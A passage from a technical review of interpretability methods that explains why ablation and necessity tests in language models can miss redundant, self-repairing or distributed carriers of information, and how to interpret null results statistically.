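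Wu and colleagues also doubt that the effect in GPT-2 is large enough to matter, since only 4.2% of answers changed. They point out that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing half the preference. But GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a loss of 46.7% would bring odds like those down to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues note that several parts contribute to the signal, so three effects of this size would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in it on one pair of facts, so the direction may only have learned to produce one particular answer.

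The two groups largely agree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues trained their own directions, swapping along them in the residual stream after layer 8 changed 70% of answers, while swapping in the feed-forward block changed 4%. The groups disagree mostly about what to call an effect that appears only under intervention, but the name matters less for finding a carrier. Neither number in the small network is a carrier, because in normal runs the first holds the information without affecting the output, and the second could affect the output but holds no information.

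In a real model, comparing the direction with the whole block is a useful but inconclusive check. Two parts of the block might both hold the information and normally cancel each other out, so swapping the whole block would also have no effect. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because it would have to be true of a great many blocks.

Wu and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that supply the signal. A direction trained on the whole attention output of layer 8 changed about 48% of answers, but a direction trained on any single head changed none. Heads 6 and 10, which earlier work had singled out, together changed fewer than 20%. Wu and colleagues concluded that the information was spread across all the heads in the layer.

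## Why removing one carrier can leave the behaviour intact

Necessity tests can also miss a carrier when a model spreads information across many attention heads, as Wu and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 small does. A researcher may remove a part that carries the request for French and find that the model still answers in French.

If a model can hold or produce what a behaviour requires in more than one way, the behaviour can survive the removal of any single part. Such a behaviour is multiply realised. Philosophers of mind use this term for mental states such as pain, which might occur in brains built very differently from ours.

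Removing one carrier can leave a model's behaviour intact for four reasons. The model may keep parallel copies of the request, say at the full stop after the instruction and at the question mark, and need only one of them. It may normally use one carrier but have a later component that takes over when that carrier is damaged. It may spread the request across many components, such as 40 heads that each add 0.1 to a French score of 4.0. Or it may use different carriers on different prompts, so that removing one ruins only some answers.

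| Arrangement | Effect of removing one part | Further evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies | No loss | Removing every copy causes a large loss |
| Compensation after damage | Little or no loss | Another component contributes more after the removal |
| Thin spread | A small loss on every prompt | The loss grows steadily as more parts go |
| Different carriers on different prompts | A large loss on some prompts, none on others | The important parts differ between prompts |

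When different heads carry the request on different prompts, averaging over prompts can make each head appear to contribute a little to all of them. If each of 40 heads carried the whole request on one prompt in 40, removing one head would lower the average score by 0.1, the same drop as if every head contributed a little on every prompt.

### An OR gate

Parallel copies work like an OR gate, whose output is on if at least one input is on. Let A be the copy at the full stop and B the copy at the question mark. The French score is 4 if the answer position can read at least one copy and 0 if it can read neither.

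| Removed | French score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | – |
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 4 |

Either copy, A or B, is sufficient for French, so neither is necessary on its own, but at least one must remain. Removing either one alone causes no loss, so if the effects simply added up, removing both would cause none either. The actual loss is 4, and the difference between that and the expected 0 is the interaction between A and B. With a third copy, C, removing any two would still cause no loss.

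Attention can approximate an OR gate by rescaling its weights. Suppose a head at the answer position gives copies A and B a weight of 0.4 each, both have the same value vector $v$, and the remaining 0.2 goes to a position whose value is zero. The head's output is $0.8v$. If a researcher masks A, the softmax raises B's weight to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and the output falls only to $0.67v$, a loss of 17%. Masking B as well removes the whole signal. If the researcher instead sets A's value to zero but leaves its key alone, A keeps its weight and the output falls to $0.4v$, a loss of half.

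Darade and Thorat's masks on their arithmetic networks showed a milder form of this pattern.

### Overdetermination in the theory of causation

Philosophers call the OR gate a case of overdetermination. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther test a simple counterfactual account of causation, on which one event causes another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first. In their example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a window. If both rocks hit at once and either alone would have broken the window, the account implies that neither throw caused it to break.

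Removing one component of a network and checking the output relies on a counterfactual account of causation, in which a component is a cause only if the output would change without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers take this account for granted and therefore systematically miss causes that would each have been enough to produce the output.

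The remedy is to switch B off before testing A. Removing A has an effect of 0 while B is in place and 4 once B is off. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed formal definitions of causation around this idea, which allow a tester to set other variables before checking whether the outcome depends on the candidate cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a related measure, the degree of responsibility, which Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004. A cause's degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on it. A carrier that is necessary by itself scores 1, each of two copies scores 1/2, and each of three scores 1/3.

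Compensation by a backup calls for a different remedy. Urbaniak and colleagues imagine a bank that checks the credit of male loan applicants and rejects everyone else outright. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her anyway, so changing only her gender suggests that gender made no difference, even though the bank never looked at her credit. Halpern's method changes her gender while holding fixed that she did not fail a credit check, and she then gets the loan. The equivalent in a network is to remove the usual carrier and freeze later components at the outputs they had in the intact run, so that a backup can't take over.

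Mueller also warns that if C depends on B and B depends on A, C does not necessarily depend on A. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who survives by ducking. The hiker ducked because of the boulder, but would also have survived had there been no boulder. Similarly, removing part of a model may change a later component that the answer depends on, yet leave the answer the same.

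A researcher can find such parts by measuring their effect on the later component instead of on the answer. Earlier work on Pythia-70M, a very small model, had identified an attention feature in layer 3 that helps to continue numbered lists, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation, and found a chain of detectors leading up to it, for particular numbers in layer 0, lists of numbers in layer 1 and increasing sequences in layer 2. But following every local dependence soon brings in far more components than anyone could interpret.

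### How researchers found self-repair

Compensation first drew attention in 2022, in work on GPT-2 small. When the model completes a John-and-Mary sentence, three attention heads, called name movers, play a large part in writing the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the intact model favours the right name over the wrong one by 2.57 logits, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. The 2022 study had identified eight backup heads that make up for the loss. Removing the backup heads together with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

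McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation between whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family. Their prompts asked for facts, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured a layer's direct effect by multiplying its output by the final output matrix, which shows how much the layer adds to the score of the model's top answer. They measured its total effect by replacing its output with its output on another prompt and letting all later layers respond. Since an ablation can also break later layers, they expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts.

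Changes in later layers explained the difference. In one example, ablating the attention output of layer 18 made the attention output of layer 20 add much more to the answer's score than before. The other attention layers hardly changed. Many feed-forward blocks lowered the top answer's score less than they had before the ablation.

The repair was only partial. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy, did not cause it, because the model was trained without dropout.

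Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair across several model families, but it was imperfect and noisy. They attributed part of it to the rescaling step before the output. If removing a head makes the residual vector shorter, the rescaling enlarges what is left. Another part came from late feed-forward neurons that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is removed. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

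### Repair that was there before the damage

Those late neurons suggest that some apparent repair is the end of an existing cancellation rather than a response to damage. If a component always cancels part of what the main carrier writes, removing the carrier also ends the cancellation, so the net effect is smaller than the carrier's direct contribution even though nothing has taken over. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general works this way.

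An invented example shows how to tell their account from a dormant backup. The second component is either a backup, which adds 2 once the main carrier's contribution falls below 1, or a counterweight, which always subtracts half of what the main carrier adds. Each sum below gives the contributions of the main carrier, the rest of the model and the second component, in that order.

| Intervention | French score with a dormant backup | French score with a counterweight |
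|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 | 4 + 4 − 2 = 6 |
| Remove the main carrier | 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 + 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Remove the main carrier, freeze the second component at its original output | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Halve the main carrier | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 | 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 |
| Remove only the second component | 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 | 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 |
| Remove both | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 4 + 0 = 4 |

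The two accounts lead to the same result when the researcher removes the main carrier, and also when the researcher then freezes the second component. They lead to different results when the researcher halves the main carrier, removes the second component from the intact model, or removes both. The example also shows that a pure counterweight can't preserve a behaviour, because it adds nothing once the main carrier has gone. The remaining score comes from elsewhere in the model.

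Ahmad and colleagues tested the effect of partial removal on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, the researchers found a core of one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. They then set the core's activation to values between the one it had on the original statement and the one it had on the partner:

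$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the original's. A dose of $\lambda = 1$ leaves the core unchanged, 0 removes the information about whether the statement is true, and −1 replaces the core's activation with the partner's. Ordinary ablations correspond to different values of $\lambda$ on different prompts, so setting a neuron to zero may remove little of its signal on one prompt and reverse it on another.

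At each dose, they measured how much individual later components supported the right verdict. The results fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The term $\text{own}_r$ is component $r$'s contribution when the core holds no information about the verdict, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope of its response to the core. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope and so acted as counterweights, while the other 16 passed on the core's signal. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A component that switched on below some threshold would not have produced a line, though Ahmad and colleagues note that other smooth curves might fit as well.

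Two further results support a fixed response. Components tended to respond more strongly the more closely their input weights matched the direction that the core writes to, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Rescaling mattered little in this task, accounting for at most 4.5% of the change in the components the researchers checked. The ratio of 52 to 16 is less informative, because the researchers selected components whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

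Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found similar opposition in undamaged models. They compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.) If both vectors are equally long, the later layer cancels a fifth of what the earlier one added. When the researchers scaled the earlier layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Removing a layer would then have a smaller effect than its own output suggests, because the correction disappears too.

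They found no such pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there. But when Ahmad and colleagues applied their doses to the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach responded linearly to the dose, and all seven were counterweights.

### Removing a candidate after the main carrier

A pure counterweight contributes nothing once the main carrier has gone, whereas a backup starts to matter at that point. Gong and colleagues use this kind of change to find backups. Their procedure needs a set of main components, $S$, that the researcher already knows about:

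1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Remove $S$, run the model again and record the new logits.
3. For each candidate, remove it from the intact model and measure how far the logits move from those in step 1.
4. Remove the candidate together with $S$ and measure how far the logits move from those in step 2.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 3 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

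The size of a change is its variance over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gives it. Changes to likely tokens therefore count more, and adding the same amount to every logit gives a size of zero. The procedure takes two shared runs plus two for each candidate, so testing the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that are not name movers takes 284 runs.

Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements on the intact model cannot always reveal a backup. They construct a case in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation and gradient, and ablating either one alone has no effect. The two can be told apart only after the main carrier is removed.

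They tested the procedure on the eight known backup heads, with the three name movers as $S$. The score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking would give 0.5.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Remove each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Remove each head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
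| Change between the two conditions | 0.941 |

Measuring only after removing the name movers is less accurate because it also picks out heads that were already important. Even the best ranking contains errors. Its average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was 0.557, compared with about 0.06 for guessing.

The result depends on which heads the researchers remove, not just on how much damage the removal does. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 closest to the name movers in depth, harm to the task and size of the change in the logits. With these sets as $S$, the average score was 0.40. If the backups were revealed by a general reaction to damage, these removals would have revealed them too.

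This doesn't contradict the dose account, which ties each counterweight to a particular signal. The high ranks of the known backups suggest that they are more than pure counterweights, because a pure counterweight's effect would have shrunk. But a component can have its own access to the name and also respond negatively to the name movers. With $\text{own}_r = 2$ and $\gamma_r = -2$, it would contribute nothing in the intact model, 1 at half dose and 2 once the signal had gone. It would look inactive and then take over after an ablation, without any switch. The straight lines in GPT-2 small make such a gradual takeover plausible, although they don't rule out a switch in heads that the intervention couldn't reach.

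After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues also held the selected heads at their original outputs, and the margin for the right name fell sharply. The change in those heads therefore produced the repair, but counterweights would pass this test too, as the invented example shows.

The main practical limitation is that the researcher must already know one route. If there are two perfect copies, removing components one at a time reveals neither, so the researcher has to find the first another way, such as by a transplant showing that one copy is sufficient. If there is a third copy, C, and $S$ contains only A, also removing B changes nothing while C remains, so neither B nor C rises in the ranking. For eight models other than GPT-2, which have no list of known backups, Gong and colleagues added their selected heads to incomplete accounts of how each model did a task. In all eight, this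 helped more than adding random sets of heads of the same size.

### A second route built on purpose

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built a second route into a small language model so that they knew in advance what a correct test should find. The model's modules share information through a channel called the workspace, a design based on a theory of consciousness. One module reads who holds each object and another reads where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the location module needs information from the other module showing that Jeff has it.

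The researchers added a direct connection between these two modules and trained two models with the workspace set to zero on a random half of the examples, so the models had to learn to work without it. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 512 after removing either route, by setting it to zero or by resampling it from another input.

| Route removed | Model 1, zeros | Model 1, resampled | Model 2, zeros | Model 2, resampled |
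|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 364 | 364 | 363 | 363 |
| Workspace | 342 | 268 | 357 | 279 |
| Direct connection | 363 | 240 | 366 | 304 |
| Both | 120 | 109 | 147 | 124 |

When zeros replace the removed part, both models behave much like an OR gate. Without the workspace, the first model loses 22 answers and the second loses 6. Without the direct connection, the first loses 1 and the second gains 3. With both removed, they lose 244 and 216. A researcher who knew only about the workspace and tested it with zeros would have concluded that it was almost unnecessary.

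Resampling the workspace leaves the models with 96 and 84 fewer correct answers, so the conclusion depends on the choice of ablation. Training had prepared the models for an empty workspace but not for a misleading one. The correct information was still available through the direct connection, and most of the extra errors probably came from the false message, a problem Li and Janson call spoofing. The resampling result is therefore good evidence that the models read the workspace, but it doesn't show that the workspace was necessary.

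A transplant gives clearer evidence of use when it should produce a distinctive answer. Suppose that in the original input Jeff has the football with him in the room, and Bill is at the hospital. In the donor input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the location module receives the donor's message that Bill has the football and looks up Bill in its own records, the model should answer "hospital", which is wrong for both inputs. Transplanting one workspace message produced this kind of mixed answer in 76 cases in one model and 134 in the other, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. When He and Wu transplanted all the relevant messages on one route at a time, the workspace produced 158 and 211 mixed answers and the direct connection produced 171 and 123, so both models used both routes.

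Both routes also affected the answer through the same step, by changing which record the location module looked up last. After a transplant through the direct connection changed the answer, restoring the original lookup brought back the original answer in 265 of 266 cases in one model and all 154 in the other. When separate routes share a step, a single intervention there can test them together.

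A model does not always develop a second route just because its architecture allows one. When He and Wu left the workspace on throughout training, the model made almost no use of the direct connection. The experiment therefore shows how a necessity test can go wrong, but not how often ordinary models have a second route.

Researchers found a backup route in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first named an object's owner and then looked up that person's locker code in a later table. Transplanting a different name's vector at layer 4 raised the number of mixed answers from 12 to 71 out of 128, so the model used the written name. But when the researchers replaced the name's keys and values with averages at every layer, correct answers fell only from 100 to 69. The model could often find the code without the name, perhaps by going back to the original statement of who owned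 the object. Wu and Shomali's evidence for a backup copy in Mistral-7B likewise came from a model that nobody had trained to have one.

### Information spread over many positions

Sometimes the prompt contains several copies of the information a behaviour depends on. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B five worked examples of a task, such as repeating a word or writing it in capitals, followed by a new word. A probe on the last token of the examples identified the task with 100% accuracy. But replacing that token's residual vector with an average from prompts for another task did not make the model switch tasks at any of the 28 layers. Setting the vector to zero or to random numbers at layer 14 left accuracy at 100%, and adding noise at any layer did not reduce accuracy either.

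They then replaced the vectors at many positions at once. With word repetition as the original task and capitals as the donor's, replacing the vectors at every output token in the examples at layer 8 made the model write in capitals in 94% of 50 tests. Replacing those at all the input tokens, or only those in the last example, never did. When they varied the number of output positions, replacing one to three had no effect, replacing ten caused a switch 10% of the time, and replacing all of them caused one 90% of the time.

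Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model distributes the task over the examples, but their results fit two of the four arrangements. Each example shows the whole task, so the remaining four examples may be parallel copies, any of which is enough. Or each may add a little evidence, with the model following whichever task has more evidence. The experiment can't distinguish these arrangements because it counted only whole answers. A graded score would fall a little with each example removed if the evidence were spread across the examples, but would stay level until the last one was removed if they were copies.

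The 94% also comes from an unusually favourable pair of tasks. Across all 56 pairs, the average was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. When two tasks differed only in a full stop after the capitalised words, transfer between them fell to zero, which suggests that the vectors held the output format more than an abstract description of the task. Where even the full set of positions failed to transfer a task, the failure of a single position doesn't show how widely the model spreads that task.

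Noise on the first token of the new question lowered accuracy by 53% to 100% in layers 0 to 14, and Cheng and Zhang call this position necessary. But that token is at least part of the word the model has to transform, so the noise may have destroyed the word and left the information about the task intact.

### Different sites on different prompts

The location of information can also differ between nearly identical prompts. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, studied five pairs of John-and-Mary sentences in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The two sentences in a pair swap who gives an item to whom, which reverses the right answer. For each pair, Khemais searched all 336 attention heads and 28 feed-forward blocks for sites whose activations, copied from one sentence to the other, would carry over the first sentence's answer. Each step of the search added the most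 helpful remaining site, up to six.

Head 9 of layer 25 appeared in all five sets, and head 6 of layer 19 appeared in four. Most of the other 16 sites appeared in only one set, and none appeared in more than three. A researcher who studied only one pair would have found six important sites, most of which would not have appeared in the next pair's set.

The model may use different carriers for different names, but parallel copies could produce the same lists. If two sites hold the same information, copying the second adds little once the first has been copied, so the search selects only one, and a slight difference between prompts could determine which. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could remove the sites found for one pair while the model processes another. If the model uses different carriers, removing those sites should do little harm.

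Khemais set all six sites to zero on the prompts where the search had found them and measured how much of the difference between the two sentences' scores remained. On four pairs, 17% to 40% remained. On the pair with Anna and Mike, 76% remained, even though copying the six sites had transferred the whole preference. The six sites were therefore sufficient for the answer on that pair, but most of the information was also present elsewhere in the model.

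## What a null result shows

Suppose a researcher hides "Reply in French" at one layer after another, then zeroes every attention head in turn, and the model keeps answering in French. The results show that no tested route was necessary. To conclude that the model has no carrier for the request, the researcher needs four further premises:

1. The tested routes include every route by which the information can reach the output.
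2. The researcher also tested the routes in combination.
3. Each intervention removed the information.
4. The measure would have shown a loss if there had been one.

If the instruction has an effect in a pure transformer but no intervention does, at least one of these premises is false. For example, if replacing "Reply in French" with a neutral sentence changes the language of the answer, the full cut must remove that effect, so a complete set of tests would have found a loss. A null result can still support narrower claims, such as that no single head is necessary for the French answer.

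### Routes nobody tested

A researcher can check whether a list of routes is complete by blocking all of them at once. If the behaviour survives, the list is missing a route. This can happen when someone masks the attention layers of a hybrid model but forgets the recurrent ones.

Searches often leave out part of a model to save time. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) searched only the last quarter of Qwen3-4B's layers for neurons that influence which number the model picks between 1 and 30. They point out that this restriction does not show that earlier layers are uninvolved.

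Running more prompts does not make up for leaving part of a network unmeasured. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give an exact example with two networks of four on-off units. In one network every unit reads the other three, and in the other the signal passes along a chain. Two steps after the input, the output matches it with a probability of 57.8% in both networks, whatever state they started in. No number of trials can therefore distinguish the networks using only the input and this output. Recording one unit in the middle would give odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct network after about 17 trials.

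### Combinations nobody tested

A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers, 4,960 triples and about 4.3 billion subsets. Testing all the subsets at one per second would take 136 years. If each layer has 32 heads, the model has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples.

These numbers matter because single parts can look unimportant even when a few of them together have a large effect. In one experiment, He and colleagues gave GPT-2 small John-and-Mary sentences and replaced the outputs of chosen heads at the last token with those from a sentence that called for the other name. Replacing the output of the best single head made the model prefer the other name 7.2% of the time. Among the 14 heads with the largest individual effects, replacing the best pair did so 46.6% of the time and the best three 90.5%. This experiment tested sufficiency, but parallel copies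 cause the same problem in necessity tests, where testing parts in pairs will miss a set of three.

Removing many components at once is a more efficient way to search. Suppose that hiding the instruction at 16 layers at once leaves the French answer intact. If hiding it at fewer layers never does more harm than hiding it at more, this one test also rules out an effect for the other 65,534 non-empty subsets of those layers. That assumption failed in the robot-control model π0.5, where one mask reduced success to zero and adding a second brought it back to 71.5%. A null result for a large set is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that removing any of its subsets would also have no effect.

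### Interventions that leave the information in place

An ablation can fail to remove the information it targets without any visible sign. Jiang's check is to train a new probe on the altered activations, which can reveal information that is still there but can't prove that none is left.

A positive control tests the whole procedure at once by running the same code on a case with a known effect and checking that the effect appears. For a mask, the obvious case is the full cut, but that is an easy test to pass. A method that detects the loss of the whole French effect may still miss the loss of 5% of it.

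### A measure too coarse to show the change

Huang and Liu found a case in which exchanging the same cache entries changes the answer in one direction but not in the other. Asked to "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]", Qwen3-4B chose 17. When they increased the activation of one feed-forward neuron in layer 29, just before the number, it chose 15. Both answers begin with the digit 1, and Huang and Liu removed the edit before the model processed that digit. The edit could therefore influence the second digit only through the keys and values stored at the edited position in layers 30–35.

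They measured the choice of second digit by

$$m = \log P(7) - \log P(5)$$

and exchanged cache entries at the edited position between the two runs:

| Layers exchanged | Run without the edit | Run with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.390, answers 17 | −0.030, answers 15 |
| 32–33 | +0.104, answers 17 | +0.257, answers 17 |
| 30–35 | −0.030, answers 15 | +0.390, answers 17 |

The entries from layers 32–33 account for about 68% of the difference between the runs, in either direction of transfer. Someone looking only at the answers would report that inserting the edited entries did nothing and that replacing them reversed the edit. The two transplants give different results because the unedited run starts 0.390 from the point where 7 and 5 are equally likely, while the edited run starts only 0.030 from it. Layers 30–31 and 34–35 gave the same pattern of answers with smaller shifts in $m$,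 so one cannot tell from the answers which pair mattered most. As a positive control, exchanging the entries from all six layers reproduced the other run exactly, so the code was copying the right entries.

Huang and Liu chose this prompt because the edit changed its answer, and the prompt was unusually close to a tie. Across 18 prompts, the median gap between 17 and 15 was 19.8 nats. The edit shifted the balance from 17 towards 15 on all 18, by an average of 0.28 nats, but changed the most likely number on only one. Counting only changed answers would have given 17 null results, even though the edit shifted the score on every prompt.

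### How small an effect the data exclude

If an intervention changes the answer with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no change in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce no changes at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which for 100 trials is 0.0295. A researcher who sees no changed answer in 100 trials can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit. It takes 299 trials without a change to get the limit below 1%. These limits are one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a little higher, at 3.6% for 100 trials.

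This calculation requires independent trials. A hundred prompts made from one template by changing the names may succeed or fail together, and testing one trained network many times does not show what another would do. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) trained a small world model, a network that learns to predict how an environment behaves, 20 times with the same data and settings. In 9 of the 20 runs, a probe could read a parameter from the network's state through one route. The 95% interval for the true rate is 23% to 68%. At a rate of 45%, a researcher who trained three networks would get a null result from all of them about one time in six.

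For a graded score, a non-significant result is not enough, because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real effect. An equivalence test asks whether the data exclude any effect large enough to matter. The researcher decides in advance what counts as large enough, for example a normalised effect of 0.05, and checks whether the whole confidence interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The usual version uses a 90% interval because it amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each bound. Here are three invented experiments that all found the same mean effect:

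| Prompts | Mean normalised effect | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero | Within ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | −0.11 to 0.13 | no | no |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | −0.002 to 0.022 | no | yes |
| 20,000 | 0.01 | 0.006 to 0.014 | yes | yes |

Only the experiments with 2,000 and 20,000 prompts support the claim that the part hardly matters, and one of these found a statistically significant effect. Researchers need to justify the bound below which they call an effect negligible. Cheng and colleagues took theirs, 2.8 percentage points, from the gain a cache relay's developers had claimed.

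A narrow interval shows that a measurement is precise, but not that the intervention did what the researcher intended. Faulty code can give precise results, so an equivalence test also needs a positive control.

### A search over many routes

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes a long search for an internal cause of language models' failure to combine skills, which mostly ended in null results. The researchers taught frozen models small skills, such as moving the first digit of a number to the end or swapping neighbouring digits. Each skill was a block of 20 learned vectors that the model read like tokens. With two blocks in the prompt, the model was supposed to apply the first skill and then the second. Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 6.4% accuracy in a single call, but 100% when it applied the skills in separate calls and wrote out the intermediate result.

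When an operation the model had learned earlier appeared in the training for a new digit skill, the model could combine the two in one call, with a median accuracy of 100%. The researchers therefore looked inside the models to find out why combining two new skills failed. They transplanted working internal states into failing runs and disabled parts that might cause the failure. In the table, a case is one ordered pair of skills from one training run on one model.

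| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Transplant, with the site chosen for each case | accuracy rose by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases |
| Transplant at one fixed site per model | better than every control in 7 of 39 cases |
| Selected readouts set to their averages | no change in any of 32 cases |
| Steering | restored no case |
| All access to the second block's keys blocked | first skill still lost in 22 of 22 cases |
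| Access to keys blocked in early layers | restored 0 of 22 cases |
| Small sets of attention heads | met none of three criteria |
| Wider search of single sites in Qwen2.5-7B | succeeded in 1 of 8 cases, with 4 needed |
| Wider search of layer bands in Qwen2.5-7B | succeeded in 1 of 5 cases, with 3 needed |

The transplants in the top row show that a change inside the model can partly repair the failure. In 18 of the 19 successful cases, they also did better than a transplant from the wrong skill. But a repair at one site doesn't show that the failure began there, and the best site differed between cases. The researchers scored the fixed-site test by the logits for the first digit, without generating answers, so it is hard to say how much worse a fixed site was.

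When the researchers masked the second block's keys, the first skill was still lost every time. This is weak evidence that the second block was not to blame, because the mask left 20 unreadable positions between the first skill and the digits. In a separate test, they put an empty gap of 20 positions there, with no second skill, and the gap removed almost all of the first skill's effect in 63 of 66 trained skills. The mask would therefore have given much the same result whether or not the second block was responsible.

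A different experiment suggests that, on some models, the second block's learned content made the first skill fail. The researchers retrained the skills to tolerate inserted text, then compared a trained second block with random vectors of the same number and length. The first skill survived the random block but not the trained one in 25 of 27 pairs on Qwen2.5-0.5B and in 23 on the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Only 9 pairs on Gemma-3-1B and 12 on Qwen2.5-7B showed this contrast, mostly because the random block also destroyed the skill.

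The researchers conclude only that the tested interventions did not identify a local mechanism sufficient to explain the loss. Many parts may interact, the researchers may have missed the relevant site, or an intervention may not have done what they intended. They warn against taking the failure of the local tests as proof that the cause is distributed. A single site outside the search would have produced the same results.

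They also compared two ways of repairing a failed pair, retraining the first skill or retraining the second. Neither had a significant advantage, but they note that they ran no equivalence test, so the result does not show that the two repairs work equally well.

### Telling absence from a failed instrument

A null result can mean that the model has no carrier or that the test can't detect one. Vakalis therefore allows for a separate verdict of instrument failure. The work examines training routes, the ways information available during training can shape a network's internal state. In one environment, a parameter stays fixed throughout an episode. A network can learn it directly from single frames, or from how the environment responds over time to known inputs.

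To find out which route a trained network relies on, Vakalis leaves the network unchanged and replaces one stream of its input with the same stream from another episode. Vakalis then tests whether a simple probe can read the parameter from the network's state. The table lists the results Vakalis requires before concluding that the frame route carries the parameter, and the alternative explanation that each result helps to exclude.

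| Test | Required result | Alternative it helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the frame information | the probe's accuracy drops | the network doesn't use this route |
| Replace the temporal information | accuracy holds up | any replacement does harm, or the network needs both routes |
| Replace both | accuracy falls to the level of no information | a third route supplies the parameter |
| Replace something irrelevant | accuracy holds up | the act of replacing does the damage |
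| Try the probe where the answer is known | it succeeds | the probe doesn't work |
| Train with one route at a time | either route can supply the parameter | one route never could have carried it |

The possible verdicts are the frame route, the temporal route, both, neither, or instrument failure. Vakalis records an instrument failure if replacing one stream disturbs the other route too much, or if a positive control is missing. A verdict of "neither" therefore comes from a working test and is a finding about the network. The procedure also checks that the replaced input still resembles the training data, because unfamiliar input could itself lower the probe's accuracy.

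In the main experiment, the frame route carried the parameter in every run, even in a setting where losing the temporal information would have raised the training loss by more. The null result for the temporal route is convincing because when Vakalis trained the network without the frame route, the same probe recovered the parameter from the temporal route with an $R^2$ of 0.90.

Results from a second architecture show that a probe's null result doesn't prove information is absent. For the temporal route, the probe's $R^2$ was about −0.03 at four different noise levels, no better than predicting the mean. Yet the temporal information improved the network's predictions by 0.014 to 0.015 nats per token. When Vakalis trained the same architecture to report the parameter, the probe's $R^2$ was above 0.92. The architecture could represent the parameter and the probe could detect it, but ordinary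 training left only a weak trace that the probe missed.

In a related experiment, the network learned a parameter from 40 different episodes. With 4, 10 or 20 episodes, the results of three training runs were too uncertain to tell whether it had learned the parameter, so Vakalis reports those settings as undecided instead of negative.

### What finitely many interventions can certify

He and colleagues prove when a series of experiments can establish a claim about how a network computes, and how many trials this takes. They define a certificate as a rule that lets an experimenter stop after any trial and declare the claim true. If the claim is false, the probability that the experimenter ever declares it true must be at most $\alpha$, usually 5%.

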